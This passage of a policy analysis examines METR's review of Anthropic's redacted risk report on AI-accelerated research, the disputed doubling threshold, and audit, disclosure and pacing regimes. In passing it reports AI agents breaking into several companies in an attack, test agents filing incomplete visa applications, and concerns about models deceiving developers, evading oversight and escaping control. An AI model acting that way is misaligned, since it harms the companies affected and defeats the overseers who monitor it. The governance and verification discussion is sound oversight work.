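Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

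The roadmap argument is serious: if a training method had made Anthropic's research much more efficient, publishing it could start the kind of race that outside checks are supposed to prevent. The argument is weaker for evidence that would help people judge the conclusions but wouldn't help anyone train a model, such as the wording of a staff survey or the number of respondents. Since Anthropic decides what to remove and has a commercial reason to remove a lot, its safety argument alone can't show that it removed the right material.

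METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. As a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Hiding such ambiguous evidence is a bigger problem than hiding clear evidence, which another expert would probably interpret as METR did. A second opinion is worth much more when careful people can disagree, and the redactions prevent most people from giving one.

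A second team that had not worked alongside Anthropic's researchers could read the full 100-page report in confidence and publish only whether it agreed, which would not reveal Anthropic's roadmap. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the report.

Readers can still examine METR's chart of index scores. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw it without the trend lines, with only released models, with only the Opus models, and with only the largest model of each period. dprkay worried that the trend lines pushed readers towards one interpretation when they could interpret the data without them. Outsiders can therefore question how METR drew its lines, but they cannot check whether the unreleased models' scores are correct.

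METR also reviewed the same risk report's section on misaligned models, relying only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication of that review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. The deeper review had less strict terms but lost most of its best evidence, probably because it contained far more that a competitor would want. The number of redactions in a report is therefore a poor measure of how open the developer was.

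### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

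METR was right about the wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes the central estimate of 1.97 correctly, but most readers would take it to mean that the company was fairly sure the acceleration was below 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, a modest figure made up for illustration, there would be about a 46% chance that the true acceleration was above 2.

In its formal review, METR could call the catastrophic risk from the July models low and still think they had plausibly crossed the threshold, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Anthropic and METR disagreed about how sure a company should be before it announces that it has reached the threshold. In its public statement, Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed while the estimate was just below it. Since the warning is meant to allow time to prepare, it would be safer to act once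 a crossing is plausible, and Anthropic could write that rule into its policy alongside the threshold.

METR had also found problems with the previous report, from February. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and an outsider can find this kind of error by looking at the raw responses. METR published its original review next to an updated one that reflected the corrections it expected from Anthropic, so readers could see what had changed.

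METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning than a survey. The leading indicators in the August report were an improvement, at least in the private version. But results from the two reports may not be comparable, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it should then apply the old and new versions to the same data so that outsiders can see whether the revision changed the conclusion.

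By November the evidence had moved closer to the threshold or past it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed. METR's range for the overall pace leaves room for either answer, depending on AI's share of the speedup:

pace due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (overall pace − 1)

| Overall pace, compared with the earlier period | Pace due to AI if AI caused half the increase | Pace due to AI if AI caused 80% of it |
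|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

If AI caused 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier level for AI's contribution to count as a doubling. METR's range extends well above that, and these figures leave out whatever AI was already contributing in the earlier period. A reader could reasonably conclude from the report either that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it had nearly done so.

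Anthropic first responded on the day METR published, when McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy, and announce new security measures. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company's position on the threshold changed within days.

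| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | The private version | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| By 8 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
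| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The system card is about one model. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

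Anthropic thus accepted the conclusion that METR's evidence pointed towards, but for a different reason. METR had argued that models already in use in July might have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic based its decision on what it expects to build. Both reasons lead to the same obligations from now on, but the choice between them affects how people judge the company's past conduct. If METR's suspicion is correct, some of the preparations were already late, whereas by Anthropic's reasoning it didn't miss a deadline in the summer.

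It isn't clear how much METR's report influenced the decision. Anthropic had its own doubts in August, new models had arrived since, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to be careful about what it tells investors. But METR had told the public that the earlier statement was doubtful, which must have made it harder for Anthropic to repeat that statement.

### What METR tested for itself

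Anthropic supplied nearly all of the evidence, so METR's independence came mostly from choosing its own methods, trying different assumptions, and reaching conclusions that Anthropic could not change. This kind of review can catch cases where a company has misread its own figures or described them too favourably, as METR did with the miscounted survey answer and the 1.97, but it gives much less protection against figures that are wrong to begin with.

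| Finding | METR's own contribution | What it took from Anthropic | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index scores rose 1.9 times as fast | Fitted the trend and varied the assumptions | Scores and dates for unreleased models | Run those models on new, secret tasks |
| Faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause | Weighed the compute figures against the speedup | The compute figures | Match them with invoices and chip logs |
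| AI caused most of the speedup | Interviewed staff and compared explanations | Surveys, headcount and records of AI use | Give similar teams different models at random |
| No clear bottleneck for 12 months | Judged the evidence | Efficiency data and forecasts | Record a forecast and check it later |

The easiest improvement would have been for METR to run the unreleased models itself. It has tested models for years, and it could have run these on Anthropic's computers so that they stayed within the company. Even a few dozen unfamiliar tasks would have shown whether Model 4 was as far ahead of its predecessors as Anthropic's scores implied. There is no sign that the scores were false, but METR would not have had to take the whole series on trust if it had tested even one model directly.

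The cause of the speedup is harder to test because developers are reluctant to give up their AI tools for a trial. They might accept a milder experiment, in which the company randomly chooses some teams to keep using the model from six months earlier, gives the others the newest one, and compares how many useful improvements each group finds. This would measure only the difference between two models, not the total effect of AI, and a few teams might not find enough improvements in a month for a clear result. Still, if the newest model made no measurable difference to what teams achieved, METR's 80% figure would look doubtful.

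Anyone can check the finding about pace by waiting, provided that METR or Anthropic writes down a prediction first. In the six months after October 2026, Anthropic's best model would gain 7 to 8 points at the old pace of about 15 points a year, and 14 or 15 at the new pace. That difference should be visible in April 2027 despite the noise in the scores, and outsiders could test whichever models Anthropic had released by then. Six months of results would be less useful for testing dprkay's suggestion that Mythos brought a jump followed by a pace only 1.63 times the old one. If dprkay is right, the gain would be about 12 points, only 2 fewer than METR's trend implies. dprkay found a difference nearly that large, 1.6 to 1.7 points, between models that share a date on METR's chart and may be two versions of the same one.

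## Who requires verification and what follows from a result

No law required Anthropic to admit METR or to act on METR's findings. Any new safeguards depend on Anthropic's policy, which the company can rewrite. A review binds a developer only if someone can penalise the developer for refusing the review and a rule written beforehand sets out what follows from the result. Illinois is the first American state to pass a law with both provisions, and its audits don't start until 2028.

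### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

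The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed version, requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and its own framework, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls.

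The developer therefore writes much of the standard that its auditor applies. An auditor can check a commitment to stop training once AI doubles the pace of research, but a developer that commits only to consider appropriate measures will pass easily. The act requires every framework to cover risks from the internal use of models, including the risk that models evade oversight, so the audit covers the monitoring of agents. It covers the AI-led share of research, acceleration and the allocation of compute only if the developer chooses to include them in its framework.

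Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on the premises and limit its notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits. The engrossed text gives the auditor no right to dispute them.

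The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour, so the largest first fine would equal about half an hour of that spending. Bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than a fine would. The act does not allow the state to stop a training run.

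One clause that could matter more than the audit forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The clause might cover a future dispute like the one over Anthropic's August statement, which was firmer in public than in private.

The limit of 10²⁶ operations is a weakness that Illinois shares with other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than the limit. The company would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded the limit, but its framework would have to cover only those models. The act includes the computing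 used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in each model's total, so the number of models left out depends on whether Anthropic counted the same way.

### Disclosure without an audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audit with the laws of California, New York and the European Union, which mostly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, report critical safety incidents and submit to the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's amended RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

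IFP points out that neither law requires developers to disclose anything specific to automated research, and adds that neither would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. This is because of how the laws define incidents. The Illinois law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Agents that break into several companies without hurting anyone may not qualify as either kind of incident.

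Two California bills took other approaches. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct by them, but it wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits. After a serious accident, that defence could be worth far more than $3 million. It would also give developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to inspect the certifiers.

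The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

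These powers are weaker over a developer's internal work. The duties apply to models on the European market, and the act's preamble exempts some purely internal use. The Commission might struggle to act on a prototype its developer never meant to release, such as the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. No routine audit would alert the Commission to such a model either.

### What Congress might add

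The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which could have stopped other states from copying Illinois.

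Trahan is now rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under her outline of 19 November, state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed it, the United States would require audits of AI-led research for the first time. But Trahan hasn't released the full text, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

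A second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would cover AI-led research more directly. IFP quotes a clause requiring reports on internal models that, unprompted, have shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A developer would have to report such a model even if it had caused no harm. Someone would still have to define "materially", and judging by the arguments over 1.9 and 2, a lot could depend on the definition.

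Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but that is short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The Trump administration has opposed milder rules than these. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, proposed by a Republican legislator, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it unfixable. The bill did not pass the senate.

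The administration may be more open to rules about incidents. Jay Clayton heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the force is considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The government would learn from such reports what had gone wrong, but little about how fast a developer was progressing.

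### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, to have a team check those controls and an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

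The accord covers the oversight of agents fairly well, because the controls must ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. It doesn't mention the AI-led share of research, the pace of progress or the use of compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore hire a different firm to check different things.

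Little had happened under the accord until 3 December, when officials and the companies met to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

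The auditors will therefore start before they have a standard to audit against, and the companies they audit will write that standard. Six companies also have four weeks to find auditors in a field that is short of qualified reviewers. Large assurance firms have the staff, but few of those people have tested whether a monitor catches sabotage. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about what she considers a giant loophole in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule, but her question is fair because nobody inspects the auditors under the accord.

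The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but it might have legal consequences. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long enforced this ban against companies that break their published privacy promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A signatory would be taking a risk if it announced an outside audit and then held none, but not if it commissioned a shallow audit and described it accurately.

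### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Only developers' own frameworks currently attach a consequence to the pace of research. Anthropic's takes effect once AI doubles that pace. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement much further away, at a model that could achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had suitable safeguards.

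A finding that progress was running at 3 times the old pace would trigger Anthropic's rule but not OpenAI's. Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, and can revise the threshold as it gets close. California can already fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. From 2028 the Illinois audit will make such breaches easier to find. The Illinois act also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days.

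| Instrument | Applies to | What an outsider checks | From | Maximum penalty | AI-led research, agents or compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | An auditor hired by the developer checks compliance with the act and the framework | 2028 for audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Agents; the others only if the framework includes them |
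| California SB 53 | The same group | Officials receive reports; no compulsory audit | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Risks from internal use only |
| New York RAISE Act | A similar group | Officials receive reports; no compulsory audit | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Risks from internal use only |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission or its experts can evaluate a model | August 2026 for enforcement | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No specific duty to report any of them |
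| White House accord | Six signatories | An auditor hired by each company assesses its controls | 31 December 2026 for hiring | None | Agents |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer that wrote it | Whatever the developer allows | Already in use | $1 million per violation under California's SB 53, if a large developer breaks its published framework | AI-led research at Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Thresholds set by a government centre

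IFP's August 2026 report proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, write guidelines before they are needed. The guidelines would state what level of risk from automated research is unacceptable, how much human oversight the research requires, and how a developer should divide its resources between capability research and safety. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government and the company would consider moving people and compute to safety research, to defences against AI misuse, or to deploying existing AI more widely.

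Crossing a threshold would prompt a decision but no automatic penalty. IFP says that nobody has to follow the guidelines exactly, and sees most of their value in making officials and companies plan ahead. This makes the proposal easier both to adopt and to ignore than a binding limit.

Obtaining the evidence is harder. IFP wants companies to publish figures on the tasks they delegate to AI, their use of compute and their pace of progress, but only voluntarily. It would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblowers. A company close to a threshold could then stop publishing the figures that would show it had crossed. IFP's other recommendations would partly address this by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing some CAISI staff inside the companies. An earlier IFP plan for that budget called for 184 employees. But a company could refuse to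 admit CAISI staff unless Congress also gave the agency a right of entry.

### A pacing agreement and competition law

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and three other state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately rather than wait for the federal government. The developers would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify it. The one-page statement leaves the companies to decide the limit, how to measure it and the penalty.

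Rivals that made such an agreement might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output. Arguing that the agreement makes products safer is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, and left that kind of policy choice to Congress.

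The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared cap on capability research restricts competition a great deal, while adopting a common definition of the AI-led share or promising to admit evaluators restricts it very little. Verification can also create a problem if developers see one another's research plans, so the verifier should report only whether each company is within the limit.

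Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law. A state might also protect one, because federal courts generally allow restrictions on competition that a state clearly orders and actively supervises. The legislators' call for a private agreement provides neither protection, although they describe it as an addition to government action. The companies may lawfully join in asking the government to impose the same limit on all of them, which is closer to what their employees requested in July. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson might not be sympathetic. Baker Botts reports that he has warned against companies using safety concerns to win rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat".

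### The United States and China

Axios reports that American developers and officials fear a slowdown would let China take the lead in frontier AI. A limit that both countries accepted would address this fear, but neither would rely on the other's auditors. Chinese officials have no reason to trust an auditing firm that an American developer chose, and American officials would trust a Chinese state inspector even less.

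In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. IFP wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. It believes that the United States could already enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, but that a reliable agreement between countries would probably need technology that doesn't exist yet.

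Some of IFP's other recommendations could make the dialogue harder. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese developers, and Congress to tighten controls on chips. Intelligence can confirm or contradict what the other side declares, as satellites did for nuclear arms treaties. But if the Chinese government expects inspectors to be spies, it will be slower to admit them.

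Incident reports may be the easiest claims to check first. If agents from a company in one country attack computers in the other, the victim has its own records of the attack and can compare them with what the first country reports. Each government could learn whether the other reports honestly without letting anyone into a data centre. A good record on incidents would give both sides some experience of checking each other, though it wouldn't show that either was telling the truth about its pace of research.

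### Training only with a safety case

OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before they continue frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. For a training run, a developer might argue that its agents can't reach the internet, and that if one did, a monitor would raise an alarm and a person would stop the run within ten minutes. A verifier could check both claims with planted test cases.

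When evidence is poor, a limit on acceleration favours the developer, which may carry on until somebody shows that it has crossed the limit. A safety-case rule requires the developer to stop until it has shown that continuing is safe, so hiding evidence no longer helps it. A safety case also addresses the danger itself, whereas a limit on acceleration could restrict fast but harmless work at a well-protected company and allow slow but dangerous work at a careless one.

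The main difficulty is deciding when a safety case is good enough. If Cotra is right that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape control, a reviewer would have to rely on judgement for the most important part of the case. The company, with billions of dollars of chips sitting idle, would also have a strong incentive to press the reviewer for a quick approval. If developers approved their own safety cases, the requirement would be little more than another framework.

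### What to do with an estimate of 1.9

Suppose developers agree not to progress at more than twice the pace of a stated earlier period. A verifier then reports METR's result for Anthropic, which was 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have to slow down if the agreement used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used either of the other two numbers.

| The developer must slow down when | Result for this report | Estimate that would trigger the rule | Error it risks most |
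|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound passes 2 | Slow down | 1.36 | Restraining a developer that is within the limit |
| The central estimate passes 2 | Carry on | 2.00 | Either error, when the true pace is near 2 |
| The lower bound passes 2 | Carry on | 2.53 | Missing a developer that is over the limit |

The triggers are calculated assuming that the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate changes. The next table shows how often each rule would require a slowdown under the same assumption, if the verifier is also equally likely to estimate too high or too low.

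| True pace | Upper-bound rule | Central-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69% | 1% | Almost never |
| 1.8 | 92% | 19% | Less than 1% |
| 2.5 | More than 99% | 87% | 46% |
| 3.0 | More than 99% | 98% | 80% |

The upper-bound rule would restrain most developers progressing at 1.5 times the old pace, which is well within the limit, while the lower-bound rule would let more than half of those progressing at 2.5 times the old pace continue. The central-estimate rule makes fewer errors at these speeds, but it would pass a developer with an estimate of 1.9 even though the interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true pace is above 2.

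The right choice depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the chance that the developer is over the limit, slowing down is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of missing a crossing > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless slowdown

With *p* at 40%, slowing down is the better choice if a missed crossing would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless slowdown. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer slows down even when *p* is as low as 2.5%, which makes sense only if a missed crossing is at least 39 times as harmful. Under the lower-bound rule, the developer waits until *p* reaches 97.5%, as if a needless slowdown were 39 times as harmful as a missed crossing. A needless slowdown would be expensive, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. But most of that cost would come from a long halt, and a developer can reverse a short one.

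The agreement could therefore attach a different consequence to each number. When the upper bound passed 2, the verifier would gain the right to run the developer's unreleased models and would repeat the measurement every month. When the central estimate passed 2, a cap on capability research would begin. When the lower bound passed 2, large training runs would stop. A report of 1.9 would bring closer inspection straight away, which would do little harm if the true pace turned out to be 1.5.

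The rule also affects how much a developer tells its verifier. If a company withholds records and the interval around 1.9 widens to between 1.2 and 3.0, the estimate that triggers a slowdown under the lower-bound rule rises from 2.53 to about 3.2, so the company benefits from withholding them. Under the upper-bound rule, the trigger falls from 1.36 to about 1.3, and the company can raise it somewhat by sharing its records. Because the width of the interval changes the trigger, the parties must also agree beforehand which uncertainties the interval includes. METR's interval left out the choice of how to analyse the benchmarks, and a developer facing a slowdown would argue for whichever analysis kept its result under 2.
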